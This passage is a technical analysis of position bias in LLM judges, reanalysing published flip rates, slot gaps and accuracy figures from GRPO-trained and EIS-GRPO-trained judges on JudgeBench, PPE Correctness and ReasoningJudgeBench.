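Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and a value of at least 22.9 would occur about twice in a million tests of an unbiased judge. The calculation excludes stable pairs. An exact binomial test is safer when there are few flips. Seven flips towards slot 1 and one towards slot 2 give a McNemar value of 4.5, which looks significant, but the exact probability is 7%.

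A result may fail to reach significance only because the test was small. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) counted which response won the majority of repeated trials on each of 29 questions. The first response won on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge ($p = 0.024$) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini ($p = 0.458$). The second result is not significant, but it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The paper treats the difference between the judges as important, although it is only four questions. It also reports lopsided verdicts on 24 of the 29 questions for both judges. This count shows position bias only if the trials on each question include both orders, because a judge that reliably recognises the better answer also gives lopsided verdicts.

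JudgeBench has 350 pairs. At a flip rate of 25%, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{350}}\approx 4.5 \text{ points},$$

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 30%. A subset of 42 pairs has a margin of 13 points. Detecting a slot gap of 5 points at this flip rate takes about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

When two checkpoints are tested on the same pairs, comparing them pair by pair is more precise than treating their flip rates as independent. Suppose the first checkpoint flips on 88 of 350 pairs and the second on 70, a drop of 5 points. If 30 pairs flip only at the first checkpoint and 12 only at the second, McNemar's formula gives $18^2/42 \approx 7.7$, which is good evidence of a change. If instead 70 pairs flip only at the first and 52 only at the second, it gives only 2.7. The flip rates are the same in both cases, so a developer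 needs each checkpoint's verdicts on every pair to distinguish the cases.

These calculations assume that pairs are independent. Pairs that share a prompt or a response tend to flip together, so the true margins of error are wider than calculated. One remedy is to repeatedly sample whole prompts at random, keeping all their pairs, and measure how much the result varies. Cai and colleagues similarly group all of one judge's verdicts on the same two models. In their simulations, 95% intervals for the differences between models contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time with this grouping. Intervals that assumed independence became too narrow as the number of judgments grew.

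### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer never flips and has a slot gap of zero, because swapping two answers doesn't change their lengths. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, this judge is right 60% of the time. Ranking by flip rate alone would still put it ahead of the judge in the 200-pair example, which flips on 35% of pairs but is right 72.5% of the time.

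Experiments with rubric judges, which choose a score from a list of described levels, show a similar limit. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ran each judge ten times per item, with the levels either in a fixed order or rotated so that each score appeared equally often in every position. Rotation improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the judges with the strongest position bias, and the other four were inconclusive. Removing position bias thus helps where the bias was causing errors, but doesn't otherwise improve the model's judgment.

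Position-consistent accuracy reveals a judge's preference for longer answers if the test contains enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. A developer can report accuracy on those pairs separately.

### Estimating an order effect with a statistical model

The slot gap depends partly on how hard the test is, because a judge with a fixed preference for slot 1 will seldom act on it when one response is plainly better. A statistical model can separate the two. *DIAL* extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a score and predicts each contest from the difference in scores. Here the competitors are the chat models whose answers the judge compares. The log-odds that the judge prefers model $i$ to model $j$ are

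$$s_i-s_j+a\,b,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores in the eyes of that judge, $a$ is +1 when model $i$'s answer is in slot 1 and −1 when it is in slot 2, and $b$ is the judge's order effect. A positive $b$ means a preference for slot 1. Fitting the model means finding the scores and the order effect that make the observed verdicts most probable.

With $b = 0.5$, the judge picks slot 1 in 62% of comparisons between equally good models and slot 2 in 38%, a gap of about 24 points. When the scores differ by 3, it picks the better model 97% of the time if that model is in slot 1 and 92% if it is in slot 2, a gap of 5 points. The order effect is the same in both cases, so $b$ allows a fairer comparison between tests of different difficulty, as long as the statistical model fits.

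The most direct way to separate the order effect from model quality, as in the *BayesJudge* model, is to judge each pair in both orders. Half the difference between a model's log-odds of winning in slot 1 and in slot 2 is $b$. Cai and colleagues prove that single-order data can also suffice if the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named model in slot 1 each time. The three log-odds are $s_A-s_B+b$, $s_B-s_C+b$ and $s_C-s_A+b$. Their sum is $3b$ because the scores cancel. If a developer instead compares every new model with one reference that always takes slot 2, there is no loop, and no amount of data can separate the order effect from the quality of the new models.

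The 21 fitted order effects differed in size and direction, and broadly tracked how often each judge's verdicts changed after a swap. The researchers also discarded 95% of the swapped comparisons from the five judges most sensitive to order. The fits that included an order effect still predicted human preferences about as well as before, while a fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time, regardless of the answers, had a similar effect.

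A single $b$ per judge is an average, so it can hide opposite position preferences on different tasks. In a simulation where the order effect varied between pairs of models, the typical error in the estimated average rose from 0.039 to 0.114. The estimate remained useful as an average but did not measure the variation. A developer who suspects that code and chat differ needs a separate $b$ for each.

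### What verdict probabilities add

A flip count records only whether the judge's preference crosses 50%. Many models also give the probability of each verdict, which shows how far the preference moved. The table shows three invented pairs judged with greedy decoding. The order effect is half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders.

| Probability of A, A in slot 1 | Probability of A, A in slot 2 | Flip | Order effect |
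|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | No | 1.37 |
| 51% | 49% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 95% | 27% | Yes | 1.97 |

A flip count misses the strong order effect in the first pair but counts the negligible one in the second as a full flip. Averaging the judge's probabilities over many pairs can reveal a slot preference before it has changed many verdicts, for example early in training.

They also change how a developer combines the two orders. In the last row, the verdicts contradict each other and would count as a tie, but the average probability for A is 61%. Wang and colleagues found that such averages usually predicted human preferences better than the most probable verdict did. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning before picking the better of two responses, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 88.6%.

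Averaging over both orders still understates how strongly the judge prefers a response. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities pulls them towards 50% whenever there is an order effect. In the last row, averaging the log-odds instead gives about 73%. Treating flipped pairs as ties also understates real preferences. In *Who Judges Matters*, the measured preference for a judge's own model family roughly tripled, to 0.211, when the analysis kept only pairs with stable verdicts. The true strength may lie between the two figures, because the judge's preference tends to be strongest on stable pairs.

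These probabilities are less informative when the judge's written reasoning has already settled the verdict. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of verdict probabilities was 0.002 for GPT-4o with reasoning and 0.065 without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.215 and 0.318. The probability after one piece of reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what the judge would have concluded after another. For judges that reason first, a developer can instead sample several judgments and use the share that favours each response, as with the training batches described earlier.

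## Do judges trained on verdict accuracy become more or less position-biased?

In two projects, one at Meta and one at Salesforce, judges changed their choice less often after accuracy training than before it when the order of the two responses was swapped. Order still affected their choices after training, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter judge changed its choice on about a fifth of pairs. Some judges became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

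### The Meta judges

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on about 22,000 synthetic pairs. The model wrote five judgments for each input and received the plain accuracy reward for each. They instructed the judge to choose either A or B and not to let the order of the responses influence it. They trained one version on each pair in a single random order, and another on both orders in the same batch, with a separate reward for each order. They chose between models by accuracy on RewardBench, so the selection did not directly favour consistency.

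The tests used greedy decoding on PPE Correctness (about 12,700 pairs) and JudgeBench (350 pairs). In the table, the flip rates and the shares of pairs right in both orders (position-consistent accuracy) are published figures, and the other columns are calculated from the published accuracies. The share of pairs right in only one order is the sum of the accuracies in the two orders minus twice the position-consistent accuracy.

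| Benchmark and judge | Flip rate | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Right in neither | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, 8B before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| PPE, 8B single-order data | 36.7% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |
| PPE, 8B both-order data | 36.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| PPE, 70B both-order data | 21.9% | 61.2% | 22.8% | 16.0% | 72.6% |
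| JudgeBench, 8B before training | 37.4% | 32.3% | 45.1% | 22.6% | 54.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B single-order data | 32.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 53.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B both-order data | 27.7% | 42.0% | 30.5% | 27.5% | 57.3% |
| JudgeBench, 70B both-order data | 20.6% | 60.0% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 70.8% |

Both 8B judges flipped less often than their starting model on both benchmarks. Training on each pair in both orders made no difference on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench it lowered the flip rate by a further 5 points, but with 350 pairs the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points if the two results are treated as independent. A large benefit would have been surprising, because when a developer randomizes the order within 22,000 pairs, the labels almost always end up within one percentage point of an even split. That leaves little overall imbalance for the second order to remove.

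If every verdict were readable, the flip rate would equal the share of pairs the judge gets right in only one order. The published flip rates are lower, probably because some verdicts were unreadable. The gap is largest for the untrained model, at 7.7 points on JudgeBench and 4.3 on PPE Correctness, and falls below 3 points on each after training on both orders. If unreadable verdicts are the cause, the published flip rates understate how much training helped. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs the judge got right in only one order fell by 14.6 points, while the flip rate fell by 9.7. Some of that improvement may be the judge learning to end with a verdict in the required format.

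The published swap results do not include the 70B judge's starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the judge's 21.9% and 20.6% show how much position bias remained after training but not how much training removed. In the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues leave the PPE Correctness figures unchanged and add two 32B judges built on Qwen3. One flipped on 14.5% of PPE Correctness pairs. The other, which had also learned to score single responses, was about 2 points more accurate but flipped on 17.0%.

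### What replaced the flips

When a judge stops flipping on a pair, it can settle on the right response or the wrong one. The difference matters because mean accuracy rises only if more pairs settle on the right side than on the wrong side:

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1 + C/N - W/N}{2},$$

where $C$ and $W$ are the numbers of pairs right in both orders and right in neither.

On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs that the judge trained on both orders got right in both orders rose from 30.2% to 39.1%, while the share it got right in neither did not change. In net terms, every pair whose verdict stopped depending on the order became correct, as would happen if the judge got better at telling the responses apart.

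The results on JudgeBench are less favourable. For the same judge, the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order fell by 14.6 points, with 9.7 points moving to pairs judged correctly in both orders and 4.9 to pairs judged correctly in neither. The judge trained on single-order data did worse. Its share fell by 10.6 points, with 4.3 moving to correct in both orders and 6.3 to correct in neither, so its mean accuracy fell by a point. It flipped less often than its starting model but was no better at identifying the correct answer.

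EvalPlanner-Llama-8B, from an earlier project, shows more clearly that a judge can flip less often and still be less accurate. It was trained on the same kind of synthetic pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses fixed examples of good and bad judgments. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested it on PPE Correctness, it flipped on only 25.7% of pairs, far fewer than either of their own 8B judges. Yet its mean accuracy was 52.7%, lower than both of those judges and the untrained Llama model.

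### Which slot did the judges favour on JudgeBench?

On JudgeBench, the response order in which the judge was more accurate switched during training, which suggests that the judge's preferred position may have changed too. For each order, accuracy minus position-consistent accuracy gives the share of pairs that the judge got right in that order only.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order | Right only in original order | Right only in swapped order |
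|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 67.4% | 42.3% | 35.1% | 10.0% |
| 8B single-order data | 48.3% | 59.4% | 11.7% | 22.8% |
| 8B both-order data | 63.1% | 51.4% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-8B | 38.2% | 62.8% | 7.9% | 32.5% |
| 70B both-order data | 68.9% | 72.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% |

As shown earlier, the difference between the two accuracies is $(2p-1)$ times the slot gap, where $p$ is the share of pairs whose winner comes first in the original order. If every judge was tested on JudgeBench in the same original order, $p$ is the same for all of them, so the difference changes sign only when the slot gap does. The difference was +25.1 points before training and −11.1 after training on single-order data, so that judge favoured the opposite slot from its starting model. After training on both orders, the difference was +11.7, so that judge favoured the same slot as the starting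 model, but less strongly.

The untrained model favoured the slot in which JudgeBench lists most winners, but these figures don't show which slot that is. The argument also assumes that a judge's slot gap is about the same whether the original order puts the winner first or second.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the 95% intervals exclude zero for both the single-order judge (about −17 to −5 points) and the both-order judge (6 to 17 points). The 70B judge's difference of −3.7 points could be chance. However, the table has only one trained judge per recipe. If preferences can drift in either direction during training on balanced data, as the analysis of GRPO suggested, a judge from a second run on single-order data might have still favoured the original slot. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about single-order data in particular, but it does show that the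 direction of a judge's bias before training does not reliably predict its direction afterwards.

The table also shows how much the preference shrank, because $p$ cancels when one judge's difference is divided by another's. After training, the slot gap was 44% of its original size with single-order data and 47% with both orders. With both orders, almost all of the fall came from pairs judged correctly only in the original order, which dropped from 35.1% to 21.1%. Pairs judged correctly only in the swapped order went from 10.0% to 9.4%. Fewer random guesses would have reduced both groups. Unreadable verdicts could account for some of the change, but even if all 7.7 points of the untrained model's shortfall belonged to the larger group, that model's difference would be 17 points instead of 25, which is still more than the trained judge's 12.

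Both 8B judges still had a substantial slot preference after training on balanced labels. Since $2p-1$ cannot exceed 1, each slot gap is at least as large as the difference in accuracies, which puts both judges' gaps on JudgeBench at 11 points or more.

### The Salesforce judges

Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger-7B, a model already fine-tuned as a judge. Their training set had about 10,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem or a logical reading question. A correct verdict earned 1, and the format of the output added or subtracted 0.5. They ran ordinary GRPO in three ways to compare it with their own method, which links the two orders of a pair. One run showed each pair in only one order, with the correct answer in slot 1 for exactly half the pairs. The other two showed every pair in both orders. One of these sampled 16 judgments per input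 instead of 32 to keep the number of updates the same, and the other kept 32 and trained for twice as many steps.

They tested the judges on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs. They reported position-consistent accuracy and consistency. Consistency minus position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders, and mean accuracy can be calculated from the identity given earlier.

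| Benchmark and judge | Right twice | Wrong twice | Flip rate | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, before training | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| JudgeBench, balanced data | 52.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 65.3% |
| JudgeBench, both orders, same steps | 51.1% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench, both orders, double steps | 51.7% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 62.9% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, before training | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
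| ReasoningJudgeBench, balanced data | 41.3% | 34.2% | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders, same steps | 38.8% | 32.8% | 28.4% | 53.0% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders, double steps | 42.0% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 53.0% |

All three runs lowered the flip rate on both benchmarks. Consistency on JudgeBench rose from 68.86% to 73.43% in the run with balanced data, and to 76.00% and 77.71% in the two runs with both orders. The gain with balanced data is only 16 of 350 pairs and could be chance, but the same run gained about 7 points on ReasoningJudgeBench, which is four times as large.

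With the same number of updates, both-order data did better than balanced data on JudgeBench but worse on ReasoningJudgeBench. It did better on both benchmarks only with twice as many steps. Like the Meta results, these results give little reason to expect much from adding the second order when the labels are already balanced.

Surprisingly, mean accuracy (last column) stayed between 53.0% and 53.6% on ReasoningJudgeBench whatever the training, and fell by almost 2 points on JudgeBench with both-order data. Xu and colleagues report some accuracy gains from these runs, which is correct for their measure, position-consistent accuracy. But those gains came from pairs whose verdicts had flipped with response order and then became stable, and about as many of these pairs settled on the wrong response as on the right one.

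The log-odds model described earlier, with $\theta$ for the judge's preference for response A and $\beta$ for its preference for slot 1, explains how this can happen. With greedy decoding, the judge flips whenever $|\beta| > |\theta|$. Suppose $\theta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.4 with A in slot 1 and −0.6 with A in slot 2, so the judge flips. If training lowers $\beta$ to 0.1, the log-odds become 0.6 and 0.2, and the judge picks A in both orders, whether or not A is the better response. Raising $\theta$ to 0.6 with $\beta$ still at 0.5 would also stop the flip.

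Flat accuracy and fewer flips therefore mean that the content of the responses now outweighs their order in more of the judge's verdicts, but the judge is no better at identifying the correct response. The table can't show whether the influence of content grew or the influence of order shrank.

### A method that increased flips

Xu and colleagues also trained CompassJudger-7B without reinforcement learning, using judgments that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written for the same pairs, again with balanced labels. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the judge to imitate those judgments, raised the flip rate from 31.1% to 37.1% on JudgeBench and from 31.4% to 42.9% on ReasoningJudgeBench. DPO on the same data barely changed the flip rate.

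Balanced labels alone are therefore not enough to reduce flips. One way GRPO differs from imitating a fixed set of judgments is that it samples the judge's own verdicts and rewards the correct ones, so on partly clear pairs it corrects the judge more in the order where the judge does worse. The teacher's texts were also unlike the judge's own, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch was one cause of the poor results.

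Fine-tuning looks harmful on ReasoningJudgeBench mainly because the judge changes its verdict more often when the order of the responses is swapped. Position-consistent accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.0%, but mean accuracy rose by about a point, to 54.4%.

### Are judges guessing on hard pairs?

Xu and colleagues looked for a new training method because judges were less consistent on hard material. The three easier benchmarks in their comparison cover helpfulness and safety, long answers to open questions, and summaries. In JudgeBench, the hard one, each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer to the same question from the same strong model. ReasoningJudgeBench builds its pairs the same way and, for each question, uses the right and wrong answers closest in length. This removes length as a cue, which could keep a judge consistent without making it correct.

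Xu and colleagues think that inconsistent judges are guessing at random, and their published figures allow a partial check. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would be right in both orders on 25% of pairs, wrong in both on 25%, and inconsistent on 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted without any judge training, almost exactly matched this pattern on ReasoningJudgeBench, with 24.3%, 24.6% and 51.1%.

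For the trained judges, guessing explains much less. If a judge tossed coins on the pairs it couldn't decide and got all the others right, it would be wrong in both orders on half as many pairs as it flipped on. CompassJudger-7B flipped on 31.4% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, so guessing would account for about 16% being wrong in both orders, but the actual figure was 30.9%. After GRPO on both orders with double the steps, guessing would account for 11%, but the actual figure was 35.9%. So for most of the pairs the trained judge got wrong in both orders, something in the responses led it to the wrong answer regardless of order.

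A judge can match the coin-toss pattern exactly without guessing at random. A judge that always picked slot 1 on half of the pairs, and chose by some irrelevant feature of the text on the other half, would produce the same three percentages. Its slot gap would be 50 points, while the coin's would be zero. Consistency figures cannot distinguish the two because they combine flips towards slot 1 with flips towards slot 2.

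### Other judges and other rewards

The RM-R1 and JudgeLRM judges were also trained with GRPO. Xu and colleagues ran swap tests on the finished judges but not on the models they came from, so the results allow only comparisons with other judges. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 was consistent on 65.5% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs and the 32-billion-parameter one on 66.4%. CompassJudger models of the same sizes, which had no reinforcement learning, reached 63.8% and 74.0%. At the larger size, each judge was right in both orders on about 46% of pairs. RM-R1 was wrong in both orders less often and changed its verdict with the order more often, so its mean accuracy works out at about 63%, compared with 60% for CompassJudger. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and JudgeLRM judges had systematic formatting problems that make their consistency hard to interpret.

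*Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on judgment reasoning produced better evaluations than either generative or classifier-based judges. This doesn't show whether position bias rose or fell, because a judge can become more accurate while its verdicts flip more often, less often or equally often when the responses are swapped.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that a format reward did not clearly improve position-consistent accuracy. The score fell from 42.0% to 40.3% on JudgeBench and rose from 48.3% to 49.3% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests whether responses obey detailed instructions. A penalty for wrong verdicts raised the JudgeBench score to 44.9% and lowered the FollowBenchEval score to 42.0%. Changes of this size in opposite directions on small tests look like noise.

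In theory, the KL penalty helps preserve an inherited slot preference. The same team trained a judge without it, and position-consistent accuracy changed from 42.0% to 42.9% on JudgeBench and stayed at 48.3% on FollowBenchEval. If the penalty was preserving such a preference in this judge, the effect was too small to see in these scores. The scores are an indirect test, because a judge can flip less often without gaining position-consistent accuracy if it settles on the wrong responses.

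### Better judgment or a hidden preference?

Two explanations for the fall in flips each fit part of the evidence. One is that accuracy training teaches a judge to tell responses apart, so order can decide the verdict on fewer pairs. The other is that training does not change the judge's preference for one slot, but this preference is not visible in the accuracy score because the score averages over both orders.

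The PPE Correctness results suggest that the judge became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Mean accuracy rose by 4 points, and the verdicts that stopped depending on the order became correct. Longer reasoning alone probably doesn't account for such gains. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a Llama 8B model that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1 but had no training as a judge. It was right in both orders on 30.5% of JudgeBench pairs, slightly below the ordinary Llama model's 32.3% and well below the 42.0% of the judge trained on both orders.

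In the Salesforce results, flips fell by up to 9 points with no rise in mean accuracy, so better discrimination cannot explain the drop. A slot preference that was hidden but unchanged is also a poor explanation, because it would have kept producing flips unless the judge's reactions to the responses had grown stronger. Meta's JudgeBench figures are more direct evidence of a change in the preference itself, which shrank by about half. This fits the earlier analysis of partly clear pairs, where the accuracy reward discourages a slot preference even though it rewards each order separately.

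The idea of a hidden preference is still correct in a narrower sense, because mean accuracy did not reveal the position bias that remained after training. On JudgeBench, Meta's two 8B judges still had accuracy gaps of at least 11 points between the two answer orders, and one judge's gap had reversed direction. Mean accuracy differed by one point between the untrained model and the single-order judge, while the gap between orders changed by 36 points.

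Some of the remaining flips come from variation between one written analysis and the next, rather than a fixed preference for one slot. Whitehouse and colleagues had their pairwise judges sample several judgments in each order and take the majority verdict. With more samples, the flip rate fell and position-consistent accuracy rose, at both 8B and 70B. Voting removes the variation between analyses, but it cannot remove a slot preference that most of them share. If a judge picks slot 1 in 65% of samples on an unclear pair regardless of order, a majority vote makes it pick slot 1 more often, and the flip rate on such pairs rises. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of which kind of flip is more common in a trained judge by running the swap test with one vote and again with many.

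## Does rewarding both orders together remove the slot preference?

The accuracy reward scores each order of a pair separately, so when a judge cannot tell two answers apart, always picking the same slot earns as much as any other guessing strategy. If this is why slot preferences survive training, a method that links the two verdicts should reduce them. Two projects compared such a method with ordinary accuracy training on the same data. Both found that it reduced flips, but the judges trained with it still flipped on 19% to 29% of pairs. Only one project's figures also give information about the slot gap. On JudgeBench, the gap was about as large as after accuracy training but favoured the opposite slot.

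### A reward for being right twice

Whitehouse and colleagues tested a reward of 1 when the judge picks the labelled winner in both orders of a pair, and 0 otherwise. The following illustration uses the invented judge from earlier, which picks slot 1 with probability $q$ on an unclear pair in either order. It is right with probability $q$ when the winner is in slot 1 and $1-q$ when the winner is in slot 2. The average accuracy reward and the average pair-level reward are therefore

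$$\frac{q+(1-q)}{2}=\frac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad q(1-q).$$

The first does not depend on $q$. The second peaks at ¼ when $q = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the judge always picks the same slot.

To find the push from training, suppose each verdict in one order has a partner in the other, and both earn 1 if both are correct. When the winner is in slot 1, only slot-1 verdicts can earn anything, and they do so with probability $1-q$. Multiplying by the derivative of the log-probability, as before, gives $q(1-q)^2$. The other order gives $-q^2(1-q)$. The average of the two, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards as in GRPO, is

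$$\frac{1-2q}{2}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}, \qquad m=q(1-q).$$

This is negative when $q$ is above one half and positive when it is below, so training pushes against whichever slot the judge prefers.

| Probability of slot 1 | Average accuracy reward | Average pair-level reward | Push on slot 1, pair-level reward | Groups of five with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 28% |
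| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.13 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 95% |

The push weakens again for very strong preferences, because the judge rarely gives the verdict that training needs to reinforce. The push disappears at $q = 1$, as it does with the accuracy reward.

A judge can also raise its pair-level reward without learning anything about quality. On unclear pairs, guessing at random in each order earns ¼ on average. Following an irrelevant feature of the text earns ½, because the judge then picks the same response in both orders and is right about half the time. The average pair-level reward is the position-consistent accuracy, which equals mean accuracy minus half the flip rate. The reward therefore works like the accuracy reward with a penalty for flips, and a judge can avoid the penalty by choosing the same response in both orders, even if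 it is the worse one.

### Fewer flips on one benchmark

Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B judge with the pair-level reward and compared it with the judge trained on both orders with the accuracy reward. The columns mean the same as in the earlier table of Meta's results.

| Benchmark and reward | Flip rate | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Right in neither | Mean accuracy |
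|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, accuracy reward | 36.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| PPE, pair-level reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| JudgeBench, accuracy reward | 27.7% | 42.0% | 30.5% | 27.5% | 57.3% |
| JudgeBench, pair-level reward | 26.0% | 45.4% | 26.1% | 28.5% | 58.5% |

On PPE Correctness the flip rate fell by 8 points, far more than sampling error would produce on 12,700 pairs. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.4% in the original order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the swapped order. The share of pairs the judge got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, while the share it got right in both rose by 4.8 and the share it got right in neither rose by 5.8. That is close to the even split expected if the judge had started picking the same response in both orders without getting better at recognising the correct one.

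On JudgeBench the flip rate fell by only 1.7 points, or six of 350 pairs, which could easily be chance. The difference in accuracy between the original and swapped orders is more informative. Original minus swapped, it was +11.7 points with the accuracy reward and −12.3 points with the pair-level reward (95% interval about −18 to −7). With the pair-level reward, the judge was right on 52.3% of pairs in the original order and 64.6% in the swapped order.

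As before, these differences are proportional to the judges' slot gaps if both judges saw the pairs in the same original order. If so, the judge trained with the pair-level reward had a gap about as large as the other judge's, but in the opposite direction. This is evidence against the simple prediction that such a reward removes the preference, although only one judge was trained with each reward. The preference appears mainly on hard pairs, and the synthetic training pairs may have been easier than those in JudgeBench. In that case, few training pairs would have been unclear enough for the reward to act on the preference. PPE Correctness cannot show whether the gap shrank on that benchmark, because its original order appears to put the winner in each slot about equally often.

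### A judge without slots

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges that read one response at a time and score it from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. They used the same pairs, splitting each into two inputs. After the judge had scored both responses, each score earned a reward of 1 if the labelled winner scored higher. The training therefore needed only the usual preference labels, not labelled scores.

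Such a judge cannot prefer a slot, but it can give both responses the same score. The untrained 8B model did so on 25.1% of PPE Correctness pairs and 26.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Training reduced these ties to 9.4% and 8.0%. In the next table, a tie counts as half a point so that the results can be compared with the mean accuracy of the pairwise judges trained on both orders with the accuracy reward.

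| Single-response judge | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy, ties worth half | Pairwise mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| 70B, PPE | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% |

Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise that the 8B single-response judge beats its pairwise counterpart on position-consistent accuracy, 53.8% to 39.1% on PPE Correctness. Much of that lead comes from how the measure treats guesses, because a pairwise judge must guess right in both orders, while a single-response judge that gives arbitrary but different scores is right half the time. With half credit for ties, the two are almost equal on PPE Correctness, which is by far the larger test. Scoring each response separately therefore removed the flips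 but did little to help the judge recognise the better response.

Ties can lower a judge's accuracy. On pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena users, the 70B single-response judge picked the preferred response 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging the scores from 32 samples raised this to 65.1%, probably because averages seldom tie exactly. The same averaging raised the 8B judge from 53.8% to 60.7% on PPE Correctness, close to the 61.9% that the pairwise judge reached in one order with a majority vote over 32 samples.

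### Comparing outputs across the two orders

Xu and colleagues kept the accuracy reward, with its small bonus for correct formatting, and changed how GRPO turns it into advantages. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as versions of the same problem. The judge generates 16 outputs for each order. If output $i$ in order $\ell$ earns $R_{i,\ell}$, its advantage is

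$$\hat{A}_{i,\ell}=\frac{R_{i,\ell}-\text{mean}(\text{all }32)}{\text{std}(\text{all }32)}+\frac{R_{i,\ell}-\text{mean}(\text{16 in order }\ell)}{\text{std}(\text{16 in order }\ell)}.$$

The first term compares an output with outputs from both orders, and the second compares it only with outputs from its own order. Ordinary GRPO uses only the second term.

Suppose the judge picks slot 1 in all 32 outputs. All 16 verdicts are then correct in one order and wrong in the other. The second term is zero, so ordinary GRPO gives no learning signal. The pair-level reward gives none either, since no pair has two correct verdicts. Ignoring the formatting bonus, the mean reward across both orders is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The first term is therefore +1 for each output in the order with correct verdicts and −1 for each output in the other. The update reinforces "slot 1" when the winner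 is there and discourages it when the winner is in slot 2.

Whether rewarding both orders together weakens a slot preference depends on how well the judge can tell the two answers apart. If it has no useful information about the pair, the two orders push its general tendency towards slot 1 equally in opposite directions, so the effects cancel. If it has some information, both orders strengthen its response to that information.

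The new cross-order term has a larger effect on partly clear pairs. In the earlier example, the judge is right 95% of the time when the winner is in slot 1 and 60% of the time when it is in slot 2. In large groups, the within-order term gives an average push of about 0.14 away from slot 1, and the cross-order term adds another 0.23. Ordinary GRPO divides by a small standard deviation in the order where the judge nearly always succeeds, which inflates the push towards slot 1. A standard deviation shared by both orders avoids this.

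### Neither term was enough alone

Xu and colleagues ran a baseline on both-order data with 16 samples per order, which is the same as using the within-order term alone. They also ran the cross-order term alone, so each term can be compared with the combination at equal training time.

| Advantage | JudgeBench, right twice | JudgeBench, consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, right twice | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency |
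|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.14% | 68.86% | 37.69% | 68.58% |
| Within-order term | 51.14% | 76.00% | 38.84% | 71.61% |
| Cross-order term | 49.14% | 69.43% | 37.96% | 68.58% |
| Both terms | 56.86% | 81.14% | 45.04% | 80.51% |

The combination did much better than the separate gains would suggest. The flip rate fell from 31.1% to 18.9% on JudgeBench and from 31.4% to 19.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Mean accuracy, calculated from these figures, rose by 1.6 and 1.4 points. The share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders also rose by 4.6 points on both benchmarks, so the judge settled on the wrong response for about three in eight of the pairs that stopped flipping, compared with about half in the accuracy-reward runs. Despite this improvement, much of the gain in the headline score still comes from consistency rather than better discrimination.

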